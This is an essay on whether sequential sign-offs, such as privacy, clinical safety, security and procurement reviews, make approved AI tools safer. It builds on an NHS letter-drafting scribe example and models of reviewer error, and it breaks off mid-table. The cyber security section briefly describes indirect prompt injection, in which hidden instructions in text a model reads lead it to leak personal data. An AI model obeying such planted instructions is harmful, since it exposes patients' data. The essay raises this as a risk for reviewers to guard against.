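# Approval Chains for AI Systems: Whether Sequential Sign-offs Select Safer Systems or Leave Risks Between the Reviewers

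## What an approval chain is and who can say no

An approval chain is a set of gates, which are reviews that a proposal to use an artificial intelligence (AI) system must pass before it can go further. The reviewer at each gate holds a veto, meaning they can stop the proposal whatever the other reviewers decide. In hospitals, ministries and government agencies, several specialist teams review the proposal, often one after another. They include a privacy team, a cyber security team, an architecture team that keeps the organisation's software working together, sometimes an ethics group and, in hospitals, a clinical safety team.

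Most of these chains developed piece by piece, with no one designing the whole. In England's National Health Service (NHS), the clinical safety standards for software date from 2009, the equality duty on public bodies from a 2010 Act, and the present form of privacy assessment from the 2018 data protection law. Each came with its own purpose and professional staff, and a hospital that buys an AI product today is subject to all three.

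### One tool, six gates

Suppose that a rheumatology consultant at an English hospital wants software that drafts clinic letters. The program records the consultation, transcribes it, and uses a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to write a letter to the patient's general practitioner (GP). The consultant corrects the draft and signs it. This example is fictional, but it follows real approval steps. Suppliers call such products ambient scribes or ambient voice technology, and NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, now in its third version, sets out what a hospital should do before adopting one. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* tells staff to check first that their organisation has approved the product, so the consultant cannot simply sign up online.

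Suppliers provide some of the paperwork, including the standard form in NHS England's *Digital Technology Assessment Criteria (DTAC)*, which covers clinical safety, data protection, technical security, interoperability, and usability and accessibility. The hospital's experts then check the form, and a different specialist should look at each part. NHS England issued a new version with a quarter fewer questions on 24 February 2026, and told buyers and suppliers to stop using the old one from 6 April. One supplier, Concentric Health, has published its answers for an app that records patients' consent, also under the title *Digital Technology Assessment Criteria (DTAC)*. Many are a single word or a link, such as "yes" to whether the app processes personal data, or a link to the security certificate. NHS England leaves the hospital to judge value for money and local fit separately, and says ambient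 voice technology may have to meet requirements beyond the form.

The privacy team, which hospitals call information governance, wants to know what personal data the tool takes in, on what legal basis, where the recordings go and who keeps them. It records the privacy risks in a data protection impact assessment (DPIA). Article 35 of the UK General Data Protection Regulation requires whoever controls the data to complete a DPIA before starting any processing that is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk, particularly if it uses new technologies. Sending recorded consultations to an outside company's model plausibly meets that test. The supplier may offer a template, as Concentric Health does, but the duty stays with the hospital. A DPIA is not a test of the software, so the privacy team does not have to find out how often the letters are wrong. A diligent reviewer may still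 raise the point, because data protection law includes a principle of accuracy.

The clinical safety officer, a clinician trained in the risks of health software, is responsible for assessing the risk of wrong letters. Under the standard DCB0129, the maker must run a risk management process, appoint a clinical safety officer and produce a safety case, which is a reasoned argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Under a paired standard, DCB0160, the organisation that deploys the product must do its own analysis for its own clinics and keep a hazard log, a running list of the ways the system could hurt a patient and what staff have done about each. One hazard NHS England cites is a tool mistaking a patient's hypothetical remark for a confirmed diagnosis. In the rheumatology clinic, a patient might mention having worried about lupus, and the GP might then receive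 a letter that lists lupus. The second analysis is useful because the maker's safety officer works for the maker (at Concentric Health the post belongs to the co-founder and chief executive, a registered doctor), so the hospital's officer is the first person to study these hazards without a stake in the sale. The hospital's officer does not have to assess whether the recordings are lawful or whether the tool saves time.

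The current versions of DCB0129 and DCB0160 date from 2018. NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management* (2018), the official entry for DCB0160, lists 1 July 2018 as the date that standard took effect. For NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, officials held 11 focus groups with manufacturers, care providers and safety officers between January and July 2025. Every group identified critical gaps, among them AI governance and complex interactions between systems, and wanted the requirements to stay mandatory. A public consultation closed on 11 September 2026. Until NHS England publishes a revision, the clinical safety officer must assess a language model with a standard written before clinics used such models.

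Someone must also decide whether the tool is a medical device, because a device has to satisfy a national regulator as well as the hospital. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) answered this for letter-drafting software on 29 July 2026. Its *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026) includes a worked example almost identical to the rheumatologist's tool, in which software drafts a letter from a consultation and the patient's record for a clinician to review and edit. That software is not a device, but it becomes one if it suggests diagnoses or if its maker advertises, with no change to the software, that it guides diagnosis and treatment. The Royal College of Physicians, a doctors' professional body, objected within days. Its *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision* argues that a program which selects what goes into a summary is already making judgements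 that influence care, and raises concern about "gaps in oversight". The college also notes that the NHS had until then required suppliers on its national list of scribes to hold Class I device registration. That requirement was weaker than it sounds, because MHRA rules require a certificate from an outside body only for devices in Class IIa and above. But device makers are legally required to monitor their products after sale and report serious incidents. Makers of plain letter-drafting tools no longer have those duties, so more of the monitoring falls to the hospital.

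The cyber security team checks whether an outsider could steal the recordings or take the system down during a clinic. It looks for a Cyber Essentials certificate (a government-backed scheme for basic defences), a return to the NHS's Data Security and Protection Toolkit, and the technical security part of the DTAC. Language models add newer risks, such as indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the model will read to make it reveal personal data. The team has no reason to study harm from a tool that nobody has attacked and that works as its makers intended.

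The architects check whether the tool can read from and write to the hospital's electronic patient record, and they ask for an integration plan and a list of the data formats the supplier supports. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a letter to hospital chiefs that the head of the MHRA also signed, tells them to buy only products that can interface with the record, whatever their regulatory status. Architects check that the tool's letter reaches the right patient's file, but not that its contents are true. Their decision still affects clinical risk, because without a working interface staff copy and paste by hand, which NHS England warns can introduce errors.

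Ethics has the weakest basis of the six. The DTAC contains no ethics section, and its accessibility part concerns whether people can use the screens. The hospital is subject to the public sector equality duty, and AI and Digital Regulations Service's *Adopters guidance*, which the NHS publishes for organisations buying such tools, advises them to consider before adoption how a technology might affect different groups. The obvious question here is whether the tool recognises everyone's speech equally well. NHS England mentions regional accents, people who speak English as a second language, and people with speech impairments. The usual document is an equality impact assessment. But the duty doesn't specify how large a gap in accuracy is too large, and research ethics committees, which might press the point, deal with research, not routine purchases.

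Procurement staff are, or think they are, the last to review the product. They ask whether the hospital may lawfully buy it from this supplier at a sensible price, and they want the completed DTAC, a contract and service levels. Under the July 2026 letter, they are also expected to make sure that someone has assessed clinical safety, information governance, cyber security, interoperability and regulatory status, and to secure rights to audit the supplier and manage changes when it updates the AI model. They therefore collect other people's answers more than they judge them. A pilot does not exempt the supplier from compliance and may last four months at most. A place on the national supplier list is not an endorsement by NHS England, which checks only that the suppliers' self-certified entries are complete.

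### Vetoes in law and vetoes in practice

On paper, few of these reviewers can stop anything. Under Article 35, the hospital must seek its data protection officer's advice on a DPIA, but does not need the officer's consent. According to *Data protection impact assessments*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), a hospital that finds a high risk it cannot reduce must consult the ICO before starting. The ICO replies within eight weeks, or 14 in complex cases, and may ban the processing. Under the guidance, this duty depends on the risk left after safeguards. If the hospital judges that its own measures have brought the risk down, it need not tell anyone outside, so its own assessment determines whether the only hard legal veto in this gate comes into play.

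The legal status of the clinical safety standards is less clear. The AI and Digital Regulations Service describes DCB0160 as a legal requirement and tells hospitals not to adopt a technology that falls short of the standards. But NHS England says health bodies must currently "have regard to" the standards, which leaves some room to depart from them for good reason. From 7 July 2025 the law on information standards changed from "have regard to" to "must comply", and from 5 February 2026 it can also bind IT suppliers. The 2018 versions of the standards are not binding in this way, and only future revisions are likely to be.

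Practice is stricter than the law. *Data and data privacy impact assessments in the context of AI research* (Gilbert, Palmer and colleagues, 2025) reports on a workshop of British AI and information governance specialists, built around three trials of AI tools at several hospitals each. It describes a DPIA as needing approval from information governance staff before a project can go ahead. If no chief executive is willing to overrule an adviser's written objection, the adviser effectively has a veto. The effect of an approval chain on AI tools depends more on this working rule than on the statute. When reviewers only advise, a senior person can weigh a modest privacy concern against a large clinical benefit, but when they hold vetoes, nobody does that weighing and the strictest reviewer decides.

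The veto is easier to find in a US federal agency. Before the Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs its own hospitals, could use the letter tool, a senior manager called the authorizing official would have to sign an authority to operate (ATO), the security approval that federal information systems need before use. Staff give the official a security plan, an independent assessment of the controls and a list of unfixed weaknesses, and the official either accepts the remaining risk on the agency's behalf or declines to. The E-Government Act of 2002 also requires a privacy impact assessment, the agency's chief information officer has a say over technology contracts, and since 2025 the White House budget office has set extra rules for high-impact AI. There is no general federal counterpart to DCB0160.

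Australian federal agencies work in much the same way. Under the Australian Signals Directorate's Information Security Manual, an authorising officer decides whether the remaining security risk is acceptable and grants or withholds authority to operate. A privacy code in force since 2018 requires agencies to do a privacy impact assessment for every project with high privacy risk, but agencies may decline the assessment's recommendations. The Digital Transformation Agency's policy on responsible use of AI in government, whose second version took effect in December 2025, adds an impact assessment for AI uses within its scope. The states are responsible for public hospitals, so the nearest federal equivalent of the clinic letter would be a letter about someone's benefits.

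### In sequence or side by side

Reviews can run in sequence, with each team starting when the previous one finishes, or in parallel, with all teams starting together. If six teams each need three weeks, the sequence takes eighteen weeks and the parallel arrangement three. Both arrangements approve the same tools if every team would reach the same verdict either way and nobody gives up waiting, because a single refusal is enough to stop a tool whenever it comes. A sequence does save later teams from reviewing a tool that an earlier team has refused, and it lets them read what earlier teams found. For example, a clinical safety officer who learns from the architects that staff will be pasting letters by hand can add that to the hazard log, while one who reviews the tool at the same time as the architects may never hear of it.

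Real hospitals tend not to fit either arrangement exactly. Participants in a workshop described by Gilbert and colleagues reported separate officers and committees with no clear order among them. They also reported cases where clinical safety sign-off waited for an approved data protection impact assessment (DPIA) while the DPIA waited for clinical safety sign-off. One participant found it easier to run a first-in-human drug study than to evaluate an AI product already on the market. The organisers convened the workshop because researchers were running into such trouble, so these reports are evidence that deadlock happens, but not of how often.

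### Two ways of being wrong

An approval chain can approve a system it should have stopped (a false approval) or stop one it should have approved (a false refusal). The sensible way to judge whether a system should be approved is to compare it with what happens without it. For example, tired consultants also leave things out of letters, so a letter-writing program that makes some errors may still be the better option.

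Wrongly approving a tool leaves a clearer record than wrongly refusing one. If the letter tool turns a weekly dose of methotrexate into a daily one and a patient comes to harm, there will be an incident report, an investigation and a file showing who signed off. If the hospital wrongly refuses the tool, the consultant keeps typing in the evening, some letters go out late, and nobody records either as a consequence of the refusal. Gilbert and colleagues observe that information governance staff "have more to lose than they have to gain" because they take on risk by approving and seldom get credit for what they enable.

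Comparing hospitals does little to identify wrong decisions. When one approves a product that another refuses, both may be right, because they may have different computer systems and plan different uses. Some wrong approvals also go unnoticed, since a subtle omission in a letter can pass for an ordinary human slip. HSSIB's *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals*, the notice of an inquiry by England's health safety investigators, reports signs that the routes for recognising and reporting AI incidents are still immature, while hospitals adopt these tools at a growing pace. Wrong refusals are even harder to detect, because a refused tool is never used with the patients who would show that the refusal was a mistake.

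The question is whether an approval chain makes the approved systems safer, and how many good tools it loses or delays. One position holds that each veto makes the approved systems safer, because a dangerous tool has to get past every reviewer. Another holds that a tool can pass every review and still be dangerous, because risks collect where no team is asked to look. A third holds that the chain rewards suppliers who have learned to get through it and pushes staff who are tired of waiting towards unapproved tools.

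## The case that each added veto makes approved systems safer

If one reviewer in a chain misses a fault, the next may notice it. In 1985, the economists Sah and Stiglitz built a small mathematical model of this idea in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*. They mainly wanted to compare centrally planned economies with markets, but they point out that their results also apply inside a single firm or government.

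In the model, good proposals bring a gain and bad ones bring a loss. Reviewers make mistakes, but each approves a good proposal more often than a bad one. They tell one another only whether they approve. Their errors are independent, so when one reviewer misjudges a proposal, the next is no more likely to misjudge it.

Suppose each reviewer approves a given proposal with probability p, regardless of what the other decides. If both must approve, the proposal passes with probability p × p, or p². If either reviewer's approval is enough, a proposal that the first refuses goes to the second. The first approves with probability p, and the chance that the first refuses and the second approves is (1 − p)p, so the proposal passes with probability p + (1 − p)p, or p(2 − p).

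If each of two independent reviewers approves a proposal with probability p, both approve it with probability p², and at least one does with probability p(2 − p). Because p lies between 0 and 1, p² is smaller than p and p(2 − p) is larger. Requiring both approvals therefore lets through fewer proposals of every kind than a single reviewer would, and requiring only one lets through more. Sah and Stiglitz call the first arrangement a hierarchy and the second a polyarchy. A hierarchy makes fewer false approvals and more false refusals than a single reviewer, and a polyarchy does the reverse.

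A chain of reviewers makes approved systems safer because it rejects a larger share of bad proposals than of good ones. If reviewers approve good proposals with probability p₁ and bad ones with probability p₂, each extra reviewer multiplies the ratio of good to bad among approved proposals by p₁/p₂. Because p₁/p₂ is above 1 for any reviewer who does better than chance, even a poor reviewer raises the proportion of sound systems among those that pass every review.

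### A thousand proposals

Suppose, using invented figures, that an organisation receives 1,000 proposals for AI tools, 700 sound and 300 faulty, and that each reviewer approves 90% of the sound ones and 20% of the faulty ones. A single reviewer approves 630 sound tools and 60 faulty ones, so about 9% of the approved tools are faulty. A chain of five reviewers approves about 413 sound tools per batch of this size, and on average only one faulty tool in every ten batches. It also refuses about 287 sound tools per batch.

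| Reviewers who must all agree | Sound tools approved | Faulty tools approved | Sound tools the last reviewer refuses for each faulty one stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 630 | 60 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 567 | 12 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 510 | 2.4 | 5.9 |
| 4 | 459 | 0.5 | 27 |
| 5 | 413 | 0.1 | 120 |

If either reviewer could approve a tool alone, an arrangement called a polyarchy, the two would approve 693 sound tools and 108 faulty ones. Sah and Stiglitz compare the two arrangements by supposing that both reviewers look at every proposal at once. The choice of arrangement then matters only where the reviewers disagree, which here means 126 sound tools and 96 faulty ones. Giving each reviewer a veto means refusing all 222. That is the right policy if the 96 faulty tools would do more harm than the 126 sound ones would do good, which requires a faulty tool to do more than about 1.3 times as much harm as a sound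 tool does good.

The number of sound tools lost for each faulty one stopped rises steeply after that, because each new reviewer has fewer faulty tools left to catch but still refuses a tenth of the sound ones. The fifth reviewer rejects 46 sound tools to stop, on average, 0.4 faulty ones. A defender of vetoes can accept this, since losing 120 sound tools to stop one faulty tool may be reasonable if the sound tools save some typing and the faulty one gives patients the wrong dose of a dangerous drug.

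The defender can also argue from incentives. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, an early version of an article they published in 1986, Sah and Stiglitz (1984) consider how the arrangement of reviewers affects which projects people propose. They assume that inventors earn more when a project is approved. With the approval rates in this example, two reviewers who must both agree are about 20 times as likely to approve a sound proposal as a faulty one. If either reviewer can approve a proposal alone, they are less than three times as likely. An inventor who can choose between the two kinds therefore has more reason to propose sound projects when both reviewers must agree. Under other approval rates the result can reverse, particularly when reviewers refuse most proposals of both kinds.

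### Layers of defence

Safety researchers have a similar idea, and the psychologist James Reason developed the best-known version. *Human error* (Reason, 2000), written for doctors, explains that a hazardous technology has many defensive layers. Some are engineered, like alarms and automatic shutdowns, and others depend on people or procedures. Reason compares them to slices of Swiss cheese whose holes keep opening, shutting and moving. A hole in one slice does not usually hurt anyone. Harm usually comes when the holes in many slices briefly line up and let a hazard through. An earlier paper, *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (Reason, 1990), described disasters as the result of many causes coming together, each necessary and none sufficient alone. If so, one more working layer can prevent a disaster.

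The Swiss cheese model comes from nuclear power. Larouzee and Le Coze (2020), in *Good and bad reasons*, trace it to a pub in 1987, where the nuclear engineer John Wreathall drew overlapping planes on a napkin and James Reason added the holes. Wreathall took the idea from defence in depth, the practice of giving a reactor several safeguards, such as a condenser to cool it, automatic systems that respond to pressure and temperature, and heavy confinement. They also review critics who find the model simplistic and too general, but defend it, partly because high-risk industries still use it.

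In Reason's terms, each reviewer in the example is a slice with a hole that lets through one faulty tool in five. If the holes are independent, a faulty tool gets past all five reviewers once in 3,125 times (0.2⁵). But many of Reason's layers, such as pilots and automatic shutdowns, work while the system is running, whereas an approval chain ends before any patient sees the tool. A consultant who corrects each AI-drafted letter is a later layer, which the hospital needs however many teams approved the software.

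### A test on mutual funds

No one ran a large test of the model for more than two decades, mainly because organisations rarely record the good projects they turn down. Csaszar (2012), in *Organizational Structure as a Determinant of Performance*, avoided this problem by studying American mutual funds, which pool investors' money to buy shares. Funds must publish their holdings every quarter, and a share's later price is public whether or not a fund bought it. The sample covered 609 funds and 153,457 purchases between late 2004 and early 2007.

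Csaszar classified how each fund made decisions using one-page reports from the research firm Morningstar. Funds with one manager were individual (324 funds). Funds whose managers split the portfolio and each bought shares alone were decentralised, which is a polyarchy (52 funds). Funds whose managers decided together were centralised, the equivalent of a chain of vetoes (233 funds). If a report named several managers but did not mention how they coordinated, Csaszar assumed that they had to agree. A research assistant coded the same funds separately and agreed with Csaszar on 96% of them.

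Csaszar counted a share as a good choice if its return over the next quarter at least matched the average of the shares the fund might have bought, which he took to be everything it had held over seven quarters. He counted buying a bad share as a false approval and passing over a good one as a false refusal. To make errors comparable across funds, he added up the returns on the shares in question and compared each total with those of 100,000 random portfolios of the same size, drawn from the same set.

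The results matched Sah and Stiglitz's prediction. Decentralised funds bought about 26 shares a quarter and centralised funds about 16. After adjusting for differences such as size and risk, Csaszar estimates the gap at 30 to 50%. Centralised funds made fewer false approvals and more false refusals, with a difference of roughly 0.15 to 0.18 of a standard deviation for each. These effects are small, and all the factors Csaszar measured together explained less than 3% of the variation in either error. But he estimates that avoiding 0.15 of a standard deviation of false refusals would raise a 10% annual return to 11.3%. Individual managers fell in between, though Csaszar could not clearly distinguish them from either group.

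When Csaszar added the two kinds of error together, all three types of fund did about equally well, and no better than a fund that picked shares at random. Agreement among managers had replaced one kind of error with the other without reducing the total, as one would expect of people who can hardly tell good shares from bad. A clinical safety officer reading a well-documented hazard log ought to do better. The study is good evidence that unanimity changes which proposals an organisation selects, and in which direction. It does not measure harm or show how much safer unanimity makes the approved pool when reviewers have real skill.

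Stock picking differs from AI approval in other ways too. A fund is hurt equally by a dollar lost on a bad share and a dollar missed on a good one, while a hospital's two errors, approving a bad tool and refusing a good one, can have enormously different consequences. Fund managers also find out within months how the shares they refused have done, which a hospital cannot do with a refused tool. Hardly any funds changed their structure, so Csaszar could compare different funds but not the same fund before and after it adopted a veto. Outside finance, he recommends unanimity for organisations that fear false approvals most. He guesses that the typical IT department is one of them, since a leak of sensitive data is worse than a missed innovation. IBM once had a similar rule, its "nonconcur policy", which let any department veto a project that another had started.

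### How many reviewers are worth paying for

If reviews were free, Sah and Stiglitz point out, an organisation could screen proposals almost perfectly by arranging enough fallible reviewers in the right pattern. Reviews cost money, and Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, work out the best length for a chain when each one costs the same amount, e. The best number of reviewers is

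n = ln(β × ln p₂ / ln p₁) / ln(p₁/p₂),

rounded to whichever neighbouring whole number does better. Here β compares the total harm from bad proposals with the total gain from good ones, after allowing for the cost of review:

β = (1 − α)[z₂ − e/(1 − p₂)] / α[z₁ + e/(1 − p₁)],

where α is the share of proposals that are good, z₁ the gain from a good one and z₂ the loss from a bad one. The e terms appear because a chain stops reviewing a proposal once someone refuses it, so a more lenient reviewer makes more work for those who follow.

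In the example of 1,000 proposals, suppose a faulty tool does ten times as much harm as a sound one does good. If reviews are free, the best chain has three reviewers. The best number drops to two if each review costs a tenth of what a sound tool is worth, or if reviews are free but 900 of the proposals are sound instead of 700. Sah and Stiglitz prove the general rule that more expensive reviews or better proposals call for a shorter chain. Even with free reviews, five reviewers are best only if a faulty tool does between 120 and 540 times as much harm as a sound one does good.

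Five reviewers in sequence would do about 3,240 reviews of the 1,000 proposals, against 5,000 if all five worked in parallel. But Sah and Stiglitz note that if every approved project loses value with each step it waits for, the hierarchy loses more value to delay than any other arrangement they study.

They also study committees, in which a project needs approval from some minimum number of members. If approval from any four of the five reviewers were enough, the organisation would approve about 643 sound tools and 2 faulty ones. A single reviewer approves fewer sound tools and 30 times as many faulty ones. Requiring all five approvals does better only if a faulty tool does at least about 120 times as much harm as a sound one does good. The case for five vetoes therefore needs a reason to let a lone objector always win. A good reason is that the objector may be the only person able to see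 the fault, but this conflicts with an assumption behind all these figures.

### When reviewers make the same mistakes

The weakest assumption in the calculation is that reviewers' errors are independent. A reviewer might approve 20% of faulty tools because each one has a one-in-five chance of getting past any given reviewer, in which case five reviewers pass an average of about 0.1 of the 300 faulty tools. Or 60 of the 300 might have a fault that nobody could find in the documents, while every reviewer catches the other 240. Five reviewers would then pass the same 60 tools as one. Even if only 3 of the 300 have a fault that nobody can find, and reviewers' errors are independent on the rest, the chain passes about three faulty tools, some 30 times as many as the table gives.

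Hospital reviewers can come to share a blind spot in several ways. Several teams may rely on the same supplier's answers to the same form, so an untrue answer about accuracy misleads them all. In a sequence, later teams also know that earlier ones have said yes. Reason warns that similar circumstances can provoke similar errors whoever is involved, and that decisions by designers and managers can leave lasting weaknesses in a system's defences. A chief executive who wants the tool by spring can put every team under the same pressure.

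To make critical programs reliable, some software engineers proposed having separate teams write several versions and settling disagreements by majority vote, on the theory that the teams would make independent mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Each program was extremely reliable on its own, but more than one failed on the same test substantially more often than independence would predict. Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, add in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish independence at the very high reliability such systems need. Approval chains have the same difficulty, since checking that five reviewers miss a faulty tool only once in 3,125 tries would require following thousands of tools already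 known to be faulty. This evidence comes from programmers, not privacy officers, but it makes independence a poor default assumption.

The approval rates need not stay fixed either. Sah and Stiglitz (1984) let each reviewer see a proposal's value imperfectly and choose a standard for approval. The best standard is lower in a hierarchy than in a polyarchy, because a reviewer there knows that someone else will check. If reviewers act on this, each one approves more faulty tools than they would alone. Whether real reviewers do so is a question for experiments.

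Reviewers may also be worse at recognising good proposals when the technology is new. Sah (1991), in *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems*, suggests that unfamiliar ideas face a high risk of refusal even when they are very good, and notes that nearly every large office equipment company failed to see a market for photocopying. If each reviewer in the example approved 70% of the sound tools instead of 90%, the five would approve only 118 of the 700. Sah suspects that innovations may not get through when technical, marketing and financial teams each hold a veto, but he listed this as a question that nobody had yet investigated.

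Sah's example also differs from the model in a more basic way. In the 1984 paper, each project has a single value, its net benefit, which every reviewer tries to judge. Fund managers fit this well, since they all want to know whether a share will rise. So would five clinical safety officers who each read the whole safety case. But hospital review teams specialise. If only one team looks for a certain kind of fault, a tool with that fault gets only one real check, however long the chain is. The other teams can still refuse sound tools, so their vetoes add false refusals but very little protection against that fault.

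## The case that risks collect where no team is asked to look

A fault that no review team looks for gets no real check, however many teams must approve the tool. A gap risk is one that no gate is responsible for checking, often because it arises from a combination of parts. Suppose the privacy team approves the letter-drafting tool on condition that it deletes every recording within a day. The clinical safety officer approves it too, because staff can compare any doubtful letter with the recording. Each decision makes sense alone, but a GP who finds a strange diagnosis in a letter will probably ring the clinic a week later, after the tool has deleted the recording.

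Proponents accept that each team may do its own job well but doubt that five or six good partial reviews add up to a review of the whole. Their evidence comes mostly from accidents in factories, power stations and spaceflight.

### Accidents in which every part works

In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), the engineer Nancy Leveson describes an accident at a chemical reactor in England. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and of cooling water into a condenser. The programmers had been told that if anything in the plant went wrong, the computer should leave every control as it was and sound an alarm. The computer had just added catalyst and had only begun to increase the cooling water when a sensor signalled low oil in a gearbox. It sounded the alarm and froze the controls, so the water stayed low, the reactor overheated, and its contents escaped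 into the atmosphere.

Every component, including the software, did what its specification required, so more reliable components would not have prevented the accident. The plant needed a rule that the water valve must always open before the catalyst valve. An engineer who reviewed only the alarm would have had no reason to write that rule.

Leveson separates reliability from safety. Engineers can test a single valve to estimate how often it will do what its specification requires, but the same valve may be safe in one plant and dangerous in another. She later wrote that safety is "a system property, not a component property", a line that appears in Understanding Society's *System safety engineering* (2014). Approval chains divide a tool by topic rather than by component, but they have the same problem. The privacy officer and the clinical safety officer can each be right about their own part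 of the form and still miss what happens when the recording disappears.

Accidents also cluster where two groups' areas of work meet. Leveson cites Leplat's research in the steel industry, where 67% of technical incidents with material damage happened in areas two groups shared, although such areas were only a small part of the total. At one plant, a signal that told transport workers the state of the blast furnace stayed broken because the furnace and transport departments each waited for the other to repair it. The US lost a Milstar satellite at launch after engineers loaded wrong data into the rocket's software. Nobody had tested the software with the actual data tape because everyone assumed someone else was doing so.

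Leplat's 67% figure is the closest thing here to a measurement, and it comes from one industry. Leveson chose the other cases, all accidents, because they illustrate her point. They show that boundaries can be dangerous, but not that faults at boundaries are more common than other faults.

### Safeguards that add complexity

In *Normal Accidents*, the sociologist Charles Perrow argues that extra safeguards can themselves cause accidents. His theory grew out of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, explain the two properties on which it rests. In an interactively complex system, parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot quickly understand. In a tightly coupled system, a change in one part spreads rapidly to others. Perrow thought that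 a system with both properties will sooner or later have an accident that nobody could have foreseen or prevented.

Safeguards are part of the system too, and they can cause accidents. In 1966 a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature broke off inside the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan. It blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. At Chernobyl, tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown.

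Review teams often approve a tool with conditions, such as deleting recordings within a day, and each condition adds another part to the system. If five teams set two conditions each, the ten conditions form 45 pairs. Any of these pairs might conflict, and usually no one is assigned to check them.

The letter tool is loosely coupled, because a consultant reads each draft and days may pass before a GP acts on it. Perrow's pessimism therefore applies less to it than it would to an AI agent that ordered tests and changed prescriptions without human review.

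Dulac and colleagues think Perrow is too pessimistic because he considers only one way to make a system safer, adding backups. Backups do add complexity, but engineers can also remove a hazard or simplify a design. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers split the airspace into sectors, limited the handovers between them and kept aircraft far apart. Similarly, a hospital can deny an AI tool access to staff email, so that the tool cannot disclose an email whatever else goes wrong. But this work happens during design, and an approval chain mostly judges designs that someone else has finished.

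### Five signatures and nobody responsible

If a gap risk does cause harm, the hospital may struggle to say whose mistake it was. The political philosopher Dennis Thompson (1980) called this the problem of many hands in *The Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*. When many people contribute to a decision, it becomes hard even in principle to identify who is responsible for the result. Many people had a part in Australia's Robodebt scheme, which raised unlawful debts against welfare recipients.

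In *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) holds a person responsible for an outcome if they helped to cause it and did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. Officials often deny that they meet the causal condition by arguing that someone else would have done the same thing. Thompson answers that if this argument excuses one of them, it excuses them all, and nobody is responsible. The excuse is especially weak in an approval chain, because any reviewer with a veto could have stopped the tool on their own.

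Reviewers can plead ignorance more convincingly when no one asked them to check for the fault. Thompson accepts ignorance as an excuse only when it is not negligent, and he expects competent officials to foresee the kinds of mistake that organisations commonly make. That moves the responsibility to whoever decided what each reviewer would check, but often no one did, because most approval chains grew piece by piece.

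In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how an organisation can know about a danger and still not act on it. The space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986 after rubber seals called O-rings failed in a booster rocket. Columbia broke up in 2003 after foam from its fuel tank struck a wing at launch. Engineers had seen both problems for years, although the design allowed neither. In a chapter of a NASA history volume (2006), Vaughan uses the term "structural secrecy" for the way an organisation's structure hides the seriousness of a problem from the people responsible for oversight, even when nobody lies.

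Before each flight, NASA engineers defended their risk assessments in a four-tier review that was formal, adversarial and open to all. But the senior reviewers depended on the project groups for information, and those groups had already decided that the damage was acceptable. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), in a chapter that Vaughan largely wrote, concludes that a process which rests on the signatures of all responsible parties "in effect renders no one accountable". While Columbia was in orbit, a manager condensed the engineers' analysis of the foam strike into a short verbal briefing and left out its many uncertainties. On the night before the Challenger launch, some engineers with important information kept quiet, partly because they were not in the right specialism. A privacy officer who notices an invented diagnosis in a sample letter might keep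 quiet for the same reason.

The seals and the foam both fell within the review's remit, so these cases are not pure examples of gap risk. They are better evidence that a team can miss a fault it is supposed to catch if it gets its facts from the applicant, as a hospital does when it relies on a supplier's form. The board also found gaps, since many of NASA's safety units had unclear roles, and found that the many layers of boards and panels had given people a false sense of confidence. A hospital that collects a signature from every team could easily assume that somebody has checked the whole tool.

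### Five specialist gates

The effect on the approved pool is easiest to see with invented figures. An organisation receives 1,000 proposals. Of these, 700 are sound, 200 have a fault within the remit of exactly one of five gates, and 100 have a gap fault, which no gate covers. The team at each gate catches 80% of the faults in its own remit. It also wrongly refuses 10% of everything else, including proposals whose faults only another team would recognise.

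A sound tool passes all five gates with probability 0.9⁵, or about 59%. A tool with a gap fault has the same chance, because it looks sound to every team. A tool with an in-remit fault passes only if the one team that looks for that fault misses it and the other four don't mistakenly refuse the tool, which has probability 0.2 × 0.9⁴, or about 13%. About 499 tools pass, of which 413 are sound, 26 have an in-remit fault and 59 have a gap fault.

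The gates make the approved pool safer, since faulty tools fall from 30% of proposals to 17% of approvals. But gap faults rise from a third of all faults to 69% of those that remain. The number of gap faults falls from 100 to 59 only because the teams refuse 41% of all tools that have no fault in any team's area, and refusing 41% of proposals at random would remove as many.

Five specialists pass 413 sound tools and 85 faulty ones. Five reviewers who each looked for every kind of fault, and made independent mistakes, would pass the same 413 sound tools but an average of only 0.1 faulty ones. Better specialists would help, but even if every team caught every fault in its remit, one approved tool in eight would still be faulty, because no team was asked to look for the remaining faults.

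How much this matters depends on how common gap faults are among the proposals, and the figure of 100 is a guess. But with these catch rates, gap faults become the majority of the remaining faults whenever they make up more than about 18% of the faults among the proposals.

### When suppliers redesign around the gates

The argument so far has assumed that suppliers propose the same tools whatever the review teams do. In practice, suppliers learn what gets refused and may, without acting in bad faith, change a tool so that its fault no longer falls in any team's remit. Leveson, drawing on the safety researcher Rasmussen, argues that people under pressure to cut costs keep exploring the limits of accepted practice. This exploration is a search rather than a random drift, so organisations ought to be able to predict it. The UK's rules on letter-drafting software make such a change easy. If a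 program counts as a medical device only because of its maker's advertising, it stops being one when the maker rewrites the advertisement.

Suppose that suppliers move half of the 200 in-remit faults into the gap, or all of them.

| | No gates | Five gates | Five gates, half the in-remit faults moved | Five gates, all moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound tools in use | 700 | 413 | 413 | 413 |
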